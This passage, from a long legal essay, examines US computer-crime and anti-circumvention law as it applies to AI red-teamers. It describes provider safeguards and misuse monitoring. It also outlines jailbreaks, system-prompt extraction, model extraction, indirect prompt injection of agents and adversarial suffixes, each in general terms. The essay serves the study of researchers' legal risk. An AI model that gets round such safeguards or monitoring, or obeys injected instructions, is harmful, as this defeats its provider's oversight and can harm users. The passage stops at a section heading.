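# Computer-crime and anti-circumvention law as it applies to AI red-teamers

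## What AI red-teamers do and which laws can reach them

AI red-teamers attack AI systems to find out how they fail. They may try to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions, repeat private data from its training, or act against the person using it. Some work for the company that built the system, as employees or contractors. Others work at universities, at nonprofits or at home, and have no more permission than any paying customer. These outside red-teamers have the most reason to worry about the law, because what they type is often exactly what a malicious user would type.

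Two US federal statutes matter most, and *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) explains both for non-lawyers. The broadest provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and trafficking in tools for doing so. Congress wrote neither law with AI models in mind, so lawyers argue by analogy to break-ins and DVD copy protection, and much depends on exactly what an attack bypasses.

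### How people reach a hosted model, and what stands in the way

The best-known models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are hosted, meaning they run on computers that the provider controls. Customers send them text over the internet through a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Every test of a hosted model therefore takes place on someone else's computer, which puts the researcher at a legal disadvantage. According to Park and Albert, research that touches only the researcher's own devices generally does not violate the CFAA. A person who takes apart a phone she has bought can make that argument, but a person who attacks a hosted model owns only the laptop she uses to reach it.

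Providers surround a model with safeguards, meaning anything that limits what the model does or who may use it. These are easiest to see by following one message from the user to the model.

A red-teamer starts with an account. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require accurate registration details and forbid customers to share their log-in. Software that uses the API sends an access key with each request. The key is a long secret string that links the request to an account and its bill. Providers may also check a customer's identity or country, and set rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time.

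After the message passes the account checks, it joins a block of instructions hidden from the user. The provider, or a business that has built a product on the model, writes these in ordinary language, such as "keep to cooking and never discuss competitors", and places them before the user's message. The model receives both as one stream of text with no strict separation, so a user can sometimes get it to reveal or disregard the hidden instructions.

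The next safeguards deal with content. One filter may inspect the user's message before the model answers, and another may inspect the answer before the user gets it. The provider also trains the model itself to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes such a stack for protection against cyberattacks: trained refusals, then separate classifiers (programs that sort text into harmful and harmless), then offline detection. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

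The last layer operates after the model has responded. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess the safety of the conversation after each response, by appending a short instruction. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a human should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A red-teamer whose jailbreak gets past the filters may still hear from the provider afterwards, because her conversation looks like the misuse the system is meant to find.

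### Limits on entry and limits on what the model will say

Some of these safeguards, such as log-in pages, access keys and account closures, control who may enter. Ordinary software checks a credential before letting anyone in. Other safeguards, such as hidden instructions, trained refusals and content filters, limit what the model will say to people the provider has already let in. A customer who jailbreaks a model from her own account sends text to the same model through the same channel as everybody else, and gets an answer the provider did not want her to have. She does not reach another computer or another person's files.

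Much of the legal argument depends on this distinction, because the CFAA concerns access, but the distinction is not perfectly clear. Rate limits do not fit it neatly, since they apply to people the provider has admitted but work by refusing requests before they reach the model. Vetting programs are a harder case. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI restricted the release of its Astra model over hacking concerns, it gave a small group of testers, including the US government and companies in a trusted-access program, full access to the model's cybersecurity abilities. What the model will say then depends on who is asking. An outsider who jailbreaks such a model gets by trickery what a vetted customer gets by applying. The engineering supports two descriptions of what she has done. The provider could argue that she has entered an area closed to her, and she could answer that there is no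 separate area, only one model with a different filter in front of it.

The providers' contracts do not draw the distinction. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a single clause against bypassing restrictions or guardrails without the company's prior authorization, and its examples include both getting round the sign-up or log-in process and using jailbreaking or prompt injection to make the model produce harmful outputs. This is sensible in a contract, because a company can forbid both, but it does not determine whether a statute treats them alike.

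### Six test cases

Red-teamers have many techniques, but six situations bring out most of the legal differences between them.

1. Jailbreaking from one's own paid account. A subscriber logs in normally and writes an input, perhaps a piece of role-play, that gets the model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Both companies forbid this: Anthropic in the clause just described, and OpenAI in a ban on bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations".

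2. Obtaining hidden instructions. The same subscriber gets the model to recite the text that the operator placed ahead of her message. Unlike most jailbreakers, she comes away with a document that somebody wrote and meant to keep private, so questions of copyright and secrecy arise as well. OpenAI forbids attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, a phrase that may or may not stretch to a page of instructions.

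3. Returning under a new account after a ban. The provider notices the testing and closes the account, and the researcher signs up again with another email address. Anthropic forbids this expressly. The sign-up page would admit any stranger, but the provider has told this particular person to stay out.

4. Using someone else's access key. A researcher borrows a colleague's key, or finds one that a developer has left in public code. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid customers to share their keys, and OpenAI's agreement for business customers forbids buying, selling or transferring them. Those promises bind the account holder first of all. A stranger who picks up a leaked key may never have seen the terms, so the contract claim against him is weaker than against a subscriber, while the hacking claim looks a good deal stronger.

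5. Bulk querying to copy a model or recover its training data. In model extraction, the researcher sends very many queries in order to imitate the model's behaviour or work out its internal parameters. In training-data extraction, the aim is to make the model reproduce text or images from its training. Any one query may be quite innocent. OpenAI forbids automated extraction of data or output and the use of output to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids training a model on Claude's outputs without authorization.

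6. Planting text that makes another person's agent act. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, sending mail or running code, through tools and accounts. The researcher puts instructions in a web page or an email, somebody else's agent reads them, and the agent carries them out (an indirect prompt injection). The researcher has logged in to nothing. The agent acts with its owner's permissions, and the person harmed may be that owner, with whom the researcher has no contract at all.

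Anthropic's policy contains an exception for security research in its section on compromising computer systems. The exception allows people to use Claude to test systems they own or have the owner's permission to test. But attacks on Claude's own guardrails fall under a different section, which requires Anthropic's prior authorization. Anthropic announced this version in its *2026 Usage Policy update* on October 8, effective November 12.

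### Prosecution, lawsuits and broken contracts

Only a government can bring a criminal case. In the United States, federal, state or tribal prosecutors do this, and they have wide discretion to decline to bring charges even when they think someone has technically committed a crime. A conviction leaves a criminal record and can lead to a fine or prison.

In a civil suit, brought by a private party who claims an injury, the court can order the defendant to pay money or stop doing something, but it cannot imprison her for the wrong itself. The CFAA and section 1201 both allow criminal and civil cases. A civil plaintiff under the CFAA must have been harmed by the access but need not own the computer. A crime under section 1201 requires a willful act for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so most academic red-teamers risk only civil claims under that section.

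Breach of contract is a civil matter too, and the claim ordinarily belongs to the other party to the contract. Park and Albert break it into three questions: whether the contract binds the researcher, whether her activity breaks its terms, and what follows if it does. Courts are less ready to enforce take-it-or-leave-it website terms than negotiated agreements, and generally will not hold a person to terms she had no meaningful notice of. Lack of notice is harder to argue for someone who has created an account, as nearly every user of a hosted model must. The consequences of a breach are usually modest. The standard remedy is compensation measured by the value of the contract, which is small for a minor breach, and companies more often just close the account. Anthropic lists warnings, throttling, suspension and termination among its responses, and says that running into a block is not by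 itself a violation. OpenAI allows users to appeal a suspension and sends most disputes with individual users to private arbitration, but it keeps the right to ask a court for an order stopping "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services.

Companies occasionally sue to deter others, although they expect to lose money on the suit. A threat can also deter researchers without a lawsuit, since answering a lawyer's letter takes time and money even when the claim is weak.

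Breaking terms of service is not in itself a crime, because a company cannot write criminal law. Terms of service are a private contract, and breaching them gives the other side a claim for compensation. Conduct is a crime only if it fits the words of a statute. The worry with the CFAA used to be that a company's terms might define what a user is authorized to do, which would make every breach look like unauthorized access. The Supreme Court removed most of that worry in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). According to Park and Albert, using authorized access in an unauthorized manner, or for an unauthorized purpose, is generally a matter for contract law and not for the CFAA. However, some courts have found that contract terms together with a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, can show that a person no longer had authorization. A subscriber who continues to break the rules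 after receiving such a letter is therefore in a worse legal position than one who has only broken the rules.

Other laws can apply to the same research. Park and Albert's guide also covers ordinary copyright, defamation, trade secrets, wiretapping and export controls. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) adds fraud law, which can be relevant when a researcher uses deception, such as by opening accounts under invented identities.

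### Which legal risks researchers worry about

Much of what people believe about legal threats to researchers comes from anecdotes. To collect better evidence, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom for *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, covering 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. They also interviewed 8 professionals, including lawyers, who support researchers in legal difficulty. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, reports that the study's interviews totalled 54 hours between November 2024 and January 2026.

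*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) summarises the results for the online publication Lawfare. It reports that participants named contract law most often, by a wide margin, because essential research so often involves a possible breach of terms of service. The CFAA came next, followed by the DMCA, defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. This ranking is plausible for AI red-teamers, since a subscriber who jailbreaks a model has very probably broken a contract, whatever a court might say about the statutes. But the risk mentioned most often is not necessarily the most harmful. One participant had spent many months incarcerated, which a breach of contract could not have caused.

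The numbers also can't be read as rates, because Park's *Research on legal risk experiences* asked for volunteers who had at some point needed to think seriously about legal risk, which excluded people who never had to. The study also covers computer science research broadly, so its lessons apply to attacks on language models only by analogy. It can still show that certain things happen. Researchers described abandoning projects, avoiding whole areas and withholding their findings. Some kept security flaws to themselves because they feared the legal consequences of reporting them, and one said that a stranger had offered a large sum for the collection of flaws and for silence.

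*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a separate pilot survey of journalists and security researchers, found that half of the respondents had received at least one legal threat, and that most of those who faced threats of any kind did not retract or change their work. This is somewhat reassuring, though the survey probably reached fewer of the people who had already given up.

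## What counts as unauthorized access under US hacking law

Violating the CFAA, unlike breaking a contract, can lead to prison. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to cover only computers that held national security or financial data or were used for the government. In 1996 it extended the law to any "protected computer", a term that now includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. In practice, that means any computer connected to the internet.

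The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists seven categories of prohibited conduct. The three most relevant to people who test others' systems are obtaining information, causing damage and trafficking in passwords.

### The offenses and their penalties

Section 1030(a)(2) broadly bans obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Under the official text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, the information can come from any protected computer and need not be secret or worth money. The provision does not require damage or an intent to harm, so liability depends almost entirely on what "access" and "authorization" mean.

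Under the Supreme Court's definition in *Van Buren*, access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file, folder or database. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied that definition to decide an appeal in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Perplexity makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user, and Amazon had told the company to keep the assistant out of its store. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions, but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. In an opinion by Judge Smith (2026), the court concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity. The court limited this conclusion to the facts before it and left open whether a company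 with more control over such a tool might itself be accessing the computers.

Congress did not define "authorization", but it defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The Supreme Court later had to decide what "so" meant in that phrase.

Section 1030(a)(5) deals with damage, which covers anything that corrupts data, programs or whole systems or makes them less available, so deleting a file counts but only copying it does not. A person commits the most serious version of the offense by knowingly sending a program, information, code or a command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorization. This version does not require unauthorized access, so someone with a valid account could commit it. The two lesser versions require access without authorization. One covers reckless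 damage, and the other covers any damage accompanied by loss, even if the intruder was careful.

Section 1030(a)(6) prohibits trafficking in passwords or similar information that would let someone into a computer without authorization. The trafficker must act knowingly and with intent to defraud, so publishing a password by accident does not violate the section.

The maximum prison terms are as follows. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximums, and a court can impose a fine in addition to prison or instead of it.

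| Offense | First conviction | After an earlier computer-access conviction |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) Obtaining information | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(A) Intentional damage | 1 year, or 10 with a listed harm | 20 years |
| (a)(5)(B) Reckless damage after unauthorized access | 1 year, or 5 with a listed harm | 20 years |
| (a)(5)(C) Damage and loss after unauthorized access | 1 year | 10 years |
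| (a)(6) Trafficking in passwords | 1 year | 10 years |

Obtaining information becomes punishable by up to five years in prison if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, if the information was worth more than $5,000, or if the access furthered another crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass). The listed harms for the damage offenses include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more protected computers in a year. Intentional damage can bring a life sentence if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death.

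### Civil suits and the $5,000 threshold

A private plaintiff must show a type of harm that a prosecutor bringing the basic information charge does not have to prove. The statute allows a civil suit only where the conduct involved one of five listed harms, and for most companies the only realistic one is loss of at least $5,000 within a one-year period. A plaintiff suing under section 1030(a)(2) must therefore show intentional access, lack of authorization, information obtained, a protected computer, and the loss. If that loss is the only listed harm, the plaintiff can recover only economic damages. The court can also issue an injunction, which is often the company's main goal. The plaintiff must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

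Loss means any reasonable cost to a victim, including responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost because of an interruption of service. The $5,000 threshold can be quite hard to meet, as *Ryanair v. Booking.com* shows, even though a few days of engineers' time cost more than that.

Ryanair sued Booking.com in September 2020 over screen-scraping, the automated copying of flight and fare data from its website. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who followed the case, described the pretrial rulings in *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*. The judge threw out the claim under section 1030(a)(2) because Booking had obtained only information that users had typed in themselves. Claims under other parts of the statute went to a jury in Delaware, and Ryanair had to prove technological losses. In July 2024 the jury found for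 Ryanair and put its loss at exactly $5,000.

The jury put Ryanair's losses at exactly the statutory minimum of $5,000, which nobody thought was the real figure. McCarthy (2025), in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, blames a jury instruction that confused the jurors. In January 2025 the judge set the verdict aside because Ryanair had not proved that the violation caused at least $5,000 in losses. According to ch-aviation, an airline news service, Ryanair appealed on February 28, 2025, arguing that the judge had exceeded his authority by reversing the jury's findings.

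The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Booking.com in the appeal with its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned of harm to data journalists, who also collect data from websites. Public reports show no decision by early December 2026 from the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

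The Ninth Circuit has not settled the matter either. In the Amazon case, the trial judge counted as loss the hours Amazon's employees spent building tools to detect and block Perplexity's browser. The appeals court decided the case on the access question and expressly declined to consider how far the loss provision extends. A company whose systems were not damaged can still argue that the money it spent on keeping people out is a cost of "responding to an offense". A defendant can reply that the company would have bought the same defenses anyway.

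### Van Buren v. United States

Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant with a valid login to a law enforcement database. His department's policy allowed him to use it only for police work, but he looked up license-plate information in it for personal profit. Prosecutors charged him under section 1030(a)(2). He was not "without authorization" to use the database, so the case was about whether he had exceeded his authorized access.

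The parties disagreed about the word "so" in the phrase "entitled so to obtain". As the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains, the government took "so" to mean "in that particular manner or circumstance". On this reading, Van Buren was entitled to the records only for police work. Van Buren took "so" to refer to the preceding words, which describe obtaining information by using a computer one has permission to access. On his reading, his reasons did not matter if he was allowed to call up the record on that computer at all.

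The Supreme Court agreed with Van Buren, six to three, on June 3, 2021. Justice Barrett's majority opinion adopted his example of two folders. A person with permission to open Folder Y does not violate the CFAA by opening it for a prohibited purpose, but does violate it by using the same computer to take information from Folder X, which is closed to him. The government's reading would have counted any limit on the circumstances of access, whether in a statute or a private agreement, and the Court considered how that would affect people who break website terms or office computer rules.

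Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito. He argued that a person who has permission to enter land for one purpose but enters it for another is a trespasser, and he saw no reason to treat computers differently.

The majority also said that in section 1030(a)(2), "without authorization" targets outside hackers, who have no permission to use the computer at all, while "exceeds authorized access" targets inside hackers, who have permission to use the computer but enter a part of it that is closed to them. In both cases, the test is "a gates-up-or-down inquiry," as SCOTUSblog quotes the opinion, meaning that a person either can or cannot access the system, or the area within it.

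In footnote 8, the Court said it did not need to decide whether only "technological (or 'code-based') limitations on access" can close a gate, or whether contracts and policies can too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls limits set by contracts and policies "policy gates" and gives the examples of Google's terms of service and an employer's rules on editing company documents. The undecided question matters to AI red-teamers because many of the rules they break are written terms, or filters inside a service that has already given them access.

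An analysis in Lawfare read footnote 9 as a hint that authentication (checking who a user is) might be the deciding factor, and expressed regret that footnote 8 left the answer open. EFF found footnote 8 odd because most of the opinion seems to point toward a technological requirement. It passed on law professor Orin Kerr's suggestion that the footnote may have been needed to hold six votes together.

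### How the lower courts have drawn the line

A group of academics challenged the CFAA in *Sandvig v. Barr*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in 2020, before *Van Buren*. They planned to give employment websites false information, in breach of the terms of service, to test whether the sites discriminate by race and gender, and they sued before anyone had prosecuted them. The judge concluded that merely violating a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the CFAA, and dismissed the case because that made the planned research lawful under the statute. The decision favored researchers, but one trial judge's interpretation does not bind other courts.

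*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the main authority on the other side. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page. In a promotion, it caused messages to go out through Facebook to its users' friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power continued. Power's users had consented, but the Ninth Circuit held that their consent was not enough once Facebook had objected, and that Power was liable under the CFAA for accessing Facebook after the letter. Techdirt's *Appeals Court* (2016) cites the letter in its headline as the reason for the result.

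Six years later, the same court gave a cease-and-desist letter much less weight. hiQ Labs, a data analytics company, copied profiles that LinkedIn members had made public. LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, the Supreme Court sent the case back to be reconsidered in light of *Van Buren*, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ again.

According to the published summary of the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), the CFAA contemplates three kinds of computer: those open to everyone, those that require authorization the user has, and those that require authorization the user lacks. A public web page belongs to the first kind because anyone can view it without authorization. If the site blocks one visitor, people would ordinarily call that a ban, not a lack of authorization.

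The two decisions are consistent if the login makes the difference, since Power was working inside Facebook accounts and hiQ was reading pages that anyone could see. But *hiQ* is a weaker precedent than people often suggest. The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction and decided only that hiQ had raised "serious questions" about whether LinkedIn could invoke the CFAA, according to the court summary on Justia's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022).

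*Power Ventures* has also been questioned. In 2024, McCarthy doubted that it was still good law in the Ninth Circuit, although the judge in *Ryanair* treated entry behind a login much as *Power Ventures* had. In the Amazon decision, Smith observed that the *Power Ventures* court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on authorization. This gives defendants a new argument about access, but it does not help someone who plainly logs in to a service after the owner has told her to stop.

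The Third Circuit went further toward a technological test in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025). NRA, a debt-collection firm, sued two former employees, Nicole Durenleau and Jamie Badaczewski. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, Badaczewski logged into the company network as Durenleau and emailed her a spreadsheet of passwords that Durenleau had made. All of this broke NRA's computer-use policies. According to the opinion on FindLaw, both women alleged persistent sexual harassment at NRA and had filed internal complaints. Durenleau resigned over the harassment, NRA fired Badaczewski soon after, and the lawsuit followed within weeks.

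In August 2025, the court ruled for the women on every claim. Wernick's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, an article for business lawyers, highlights the court's condition that "absent evidence of code-based hacking", an employer cannot use the CFAA against current employees for breaking workplace computer rules. The Third Circuit's October 7 order in *NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau* (2025) replaced the August opinion with an amended one, but kept the judgment and refused a rehearing before the full court. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on March 30, 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). That leaves the ruling in force in the Third Circuit but does not endorse it for the rest of the country.

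In *NRA Group*, Badaczewski, a current employee, got past an authentication check using the login of a colleague who wanted her to have it. That still looks like something that should count as unauthorized access under a code-based test, as NRA argued in its *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025), where it also objected that the court had required too guilty a state of mind. A court could easily treat a stranger with a stolen password differently, and the holding about current employees would not prevent that.

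### Code-based and contract-based authorization

Under the code-based reading, a person accesses a computer without authorization only if she gets past a technical barrier meant to keep her out, such as a password prompt. The best argument for this reading is that it gives people fair warning. A person knows when a login page has stopped her, but hardly anyone knows the terms of every site they use, and a company can rewrite those terms overnight.

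Courts also interpret the CFAA under the rule of lenity, which resolves real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and they apply the same interpretation in civil cases. The court in the Amazon case relied on this rule and worried that Amazon's approach might expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The statute's structure also supports reading "authorization" as something that credentials provide, because the password-trafficking offense uses the word that way and it would naturally have the same meaning a few lines earlier.

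The objection is that Congress wrote "authorization", not "technical barrier", and the Ninth Circuit itself treats "without authorization" as a plain, non-technical phrase meaning without permission. NRA unsuccessfully made a similar argument, that the Third Circuit had narrowed the statute contrary to its text.

Software also sometimes admits people by mistake, which makes it hard to define authorization by what the code allows. In *United States v. Thompson*, a prosecution in Washington State, the defendant argued that her scanning tool had merely detected misconfigured websites. Nixon Peabody (2022), a law firm, reports that the judge refused to dismiss the hacking charges on that theory. If he was right, access can be unauthorized even when the software permits it, and a court has to consider what the owner intended as well as what the software did. Stolen passwords raise the same problem,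 since software that accepts one is working as designed.

For this reason, few people defend a test based only on code. The Congressional Research Service describes a compromise, which it attributes to a scholar whom the *Van Buren* opinion cites throughout. The test is mostly technological, but written rules help to show what a barrier is for. If a company password-protects a system but shares the password and has a policy permitting people to use it, the barrier does not exclude them.

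Under the contract-based reading, an owner can close a gate through a contract or policy, without a technical barrier. The best argument for this reading comes from property law, where a landowner can tell a visitor to leave without building a wall. *Van Buren* ruled out limits based on purpose, but an owner might still be able to put an area of a computer off limits entirely. The Congressional Research Service illustrates this with an employee who plays solitaire at work. If the employer's policy restricts computers to business purposes, she has not violated the CFAA. If the policy forbids anyone to open the "games" folder, she might have violated it under this reading, even though the folder has no password.

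The solitaire example counts against this reading, because it is hard to believe that Congress meant to make one of those games a possible federal crime and not the other. A competent drafter can also reword almost any limit on purpose as a limit on entry. Van Buren's own department policy, for example, could be written as "no one may enter this database except for police work." If such rewording were enough to change the result, the decision would protect only people whose employers had phrased the limit as one on purpose.

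Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* tries to limit the problem by separating insiders from outsiders. Employees and business partners have agreed to rules, so those rules might limit their access. Outsiders cannot be made to agree to rules, and would be liable only for bypassing a technical barrier. This distinction works well for a stranger reading a public page, but less well for someone who has clicked "I agree" to open an account, because she is an outsider who has accepted the company's terms.

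A letter telling a specific person to stay off a service avoids much of the trouble with written terms, because the recipient cannot claim that she never read it or did not know it applied to her. Under *Power Ventures*, ignoring such a letter is legally risky if the service is behind a login, while *hiQ* suggests that the letter has little effect if the page is public. Many services fall between the two because they require a password but give an account to anyone who asks. Neither decision settles whether such a service counts as closed or public for someone it has told to stay away.

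## Whether getting past a model's safeguards is unauthorized access

As of early December 2026, no US court has decided whether a person who jailbreaks a hosted model from her own account violates the CFAA. Lawyers have to reason from decisions about police databases, scraped web pages and shared passwords, and from a small body of scholarship.

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), University of Arkansas law professor Ido Kilovaty makes the most direct argument that jailbreaking violates the statute. He calls jailbreaking "prompt injection", by which he means a user wording her own request so that the model produces forbidden content, not an attacker planting text for someone else's agent to read.

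Kilovaty applies the gates-up-or-down test by asking whether any code prevents the user from performing an action or reaching some data. He argues that the restrictions on what a model may write are code, so they form a gate, and that a crafted prompt gets past that gate much as an SQL injection attack gets past the limits of a database. He also argues that the text the model then writes is information obtained from a protected computer, and that a person who engineers such a prompt does so deliberately, which satisfies the intent requirement. If all four claims hold, a jailbreak is a crime under section 1030(a)(2).

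In 2024, Kilovaty described getting past a model's safeguards as access without authorization. His *Hacking Generative AI* (2025) instead describes it as access in excess of authorization, because the attacker reaches portions of the AI that its developers did not open to her. The later version fits *Van Buren* better, since a subscriber plainly has some permission to use the service. But it also requires him to show that a model has separate portions, some of them closed to the subscriber.

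In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) raise many of the objections to Kilovaty's argument but do not reject his conclusion. They think there is a reasonable case that prompt attacks violate the CFAA, even when the attacker is testing security in good faith, but that the uncertainty after *Van Buren* leaves room for narrower readings.

### Whether a safeguard is a gate

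According to Albert and colleagues, whether getting past a model's safeguards is unauthorized access depends largely on whether the user already has access to the model. Someone who has no right to use the model and bypasses a login accesses it without authorization, and what she types afterwards hardly matters. A subscriber is allowed to log in, so under *Van Buren* the case against her depends on what counts as an area of a language model and whether any area is closed to her.

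An AI service could be divided into areas in several ways. The prompt box might be one area, and the hidden instructions and the underlying model might be others, in which case a jailbreaker uses her access to the box to reach an area she isn't allowed to enter. Or the whole service might be a single area. Albert and colleagues remark that if a model is just a more powerful database, with no internal divisions, the scope of liability increases. That seems backwards, at least for a subscriber, because she already has permission to be in the only area there is.

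The *Van Buren* opinion supports both sides, because the Court described the offense in two ways. In some passages, a person exceeds authorized access by entering a part of the computer that is closed to her. A jailbreaker doesn't enter any new part of the computer. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who speaks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Hackers call this social engineering, and it rarely leads to liability under the CFAA. In another passage, the Court described the offense as obtaining information located in areas that are "off limits", without suggesting that the person must enter those areas. Under that wording, a jailbreaker might be liable.

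The first description looks stronger in 2026 than it did in 2024, because Smith's opinion in the Amazon case depended on who had entered the computers. The second description helps Kilovaty less than it seems to. The Court's examples of areas, such as files and folders, exist before anyone asks for them, and a person with the right permission can open them. A topic the model declines to discuss is not an area in this sense. If it were, a provider could close off a new area and so create a new federal crime by adding a sentence to the hidden instructions.

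Another objection draws on Orin Kerr's distinction between real barriers and speed bumps. *Norms of Computer Trespass* (Kerr 2016) argues that getting past a real barrier can be a trespass but getting past a speed bump cannot. Kerr's speed bumps include blocks on a visitor's internet address and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that website visitors solve to prove they are human. A model's safeguards resemble speed bumps because they work by probability, so a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another. Kilovaty concedes that the distinction is difficult to apply to AI, and asks how good the code must be to count as a real barrier.

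However, Kerr distinguishes barriers mainly by whether they authenticate people and admit only those with special rights, rather than by their strength. He considers guessing someone's password a trespass, like picking a lock, but not using software to solve a CAPTCHA, because the site shows the answer to everybody. A decade earlier, he had proposed that unauthorized access meant circumventing a "code-based restriction", which is close to Kilovaty's premise. He gave up that definition in 2016 because it had proved vague.

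Under the authentication test, an ordinary safeguard is not a gate, because filters and trained refusals respond to what a message contains and usually apply to every subscriber alike. Kilovaty also calls the restrictions "hard-coded", which is wrong for many of them. A classifier that stops a message before it reaches the model is at least separate software, but a trained refusal is a tendency the model learned in training, and no line of code contains the rule.

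It is uncertain how much weight a court would give this. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit quoted Kerr's view that a barrier on the web needs an authentication requirement, such as a password gate (reproduced in Spill's *AI Agents and the CFAA*). But the case concerned public web pages, and a judge who prefers the contract-based reading might not require a filter to check anyone's identity.

### The comparison with SQL injection

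Programs use SQL (structured query language) to send commands to databases. When a visitor types a name into a website's search box, the site may insert the name into an SQL command and send it to its database. On a badly configured site, a visitor can type in additional SQL, and the database will execute it. She can then read, alter or delete records that the site's owner did not intend to publish.

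Jailbreaks do resemble this attack in that text that should only be input ends up working as a command. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, consider this weakness fundamental to the design of language models.

Kilovaty cites Kerr's view that SQL injection is unauthorized and illegal. Kerr bases this view on *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court decision about a program that spread across the early internet, partly by exploiting a flaw in mail software. He compares breaking in by using a command contrary to its intended function to entering a house through the chimney. A provider could make the same argument about a jailbreak, since the provider offers the chat box for permitted requests and the attacker uses it for something else. This reasoning is probably the strongest support in existing case law for Kilovaty's position. It requires that the attacker has broken in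 somewhere, but the safeguard itself need not be a password gate.

It is hard to say what a red-teamer has broken into when she jailbreaks a model. An SQL injection attack gives the attacker access to a private database behind a website, whereas a typical jailbreak gives her an answer that the model generates the same way it generates any other, without exposing another customer's records.

The comparison is much closer when the model has access to a database. Suppose a shop's chatbot can look up orders, and a customer writes a prompt that makes it fetch a stranger's order. She has obtained a record from a database that is closed to her, which is very similar to the Folder X example in *Van Buren*. Her use of plain English to get the record probably should not matter to a court.

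### Information and intent

According to Kilovaty, it makes little difference whether a computer stored the information or generated it on the spot. Albert and colleagues do not contest this, and they note that courts interpret the information requirement broadly, so merely observing data is likely to be enough. But this step is hard to reconcile with the previous one. If a subscriber is liable only for obtaining information located in a closed area, text that did not exist until the model wrote it does not qualify, because it was never located there.

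Treating a safeguard bypass as unauthorized access would also make a great many people offenders. If a prompt that elicits malware is unauthorized access, so is a prompt that gets a homework helper to write a rude limerick. Kilovaty wants prosecutors to pursue only the dangerous cases, such as malicious code, pornographic deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. But the CFAA, as he acknowledges, considers the value of information, and it does not consider how dangerous the information is. Working malware with no market price might therefore bring only a misdemeanor charge, unless some other aggravating factor applied. Kilovaty suggests that the law may need a new approach to authorization, based more on the user's state of mind and the content generated. That proposal would be better addressed to Congress than to a judge applying the present statute.

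For intent, his example is the adversarial suffix, a string of letters and symbols that researchers add to the end of a request. A model refused to write a social media post encouraging drunk driving, then wrote it when the researchers added the suffix. Nobody types such a string by accident, but using one shows only that the person expected a refusal and meant to get around it. The statute requires intentional unauthorized access, and the person may never have thought of a refusal as denying them access.

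A public-spirited motive is no defense. Albert and colleagues explain that courts ask whether the access was the person's conscious objective, so a researcher who bypasses a login to report the flaw is as liable as one who means to exploit it. A careful red-teamer may be easier to convict than a casual user because she has recorded every attempt.

### When an adversarial input counts as damage

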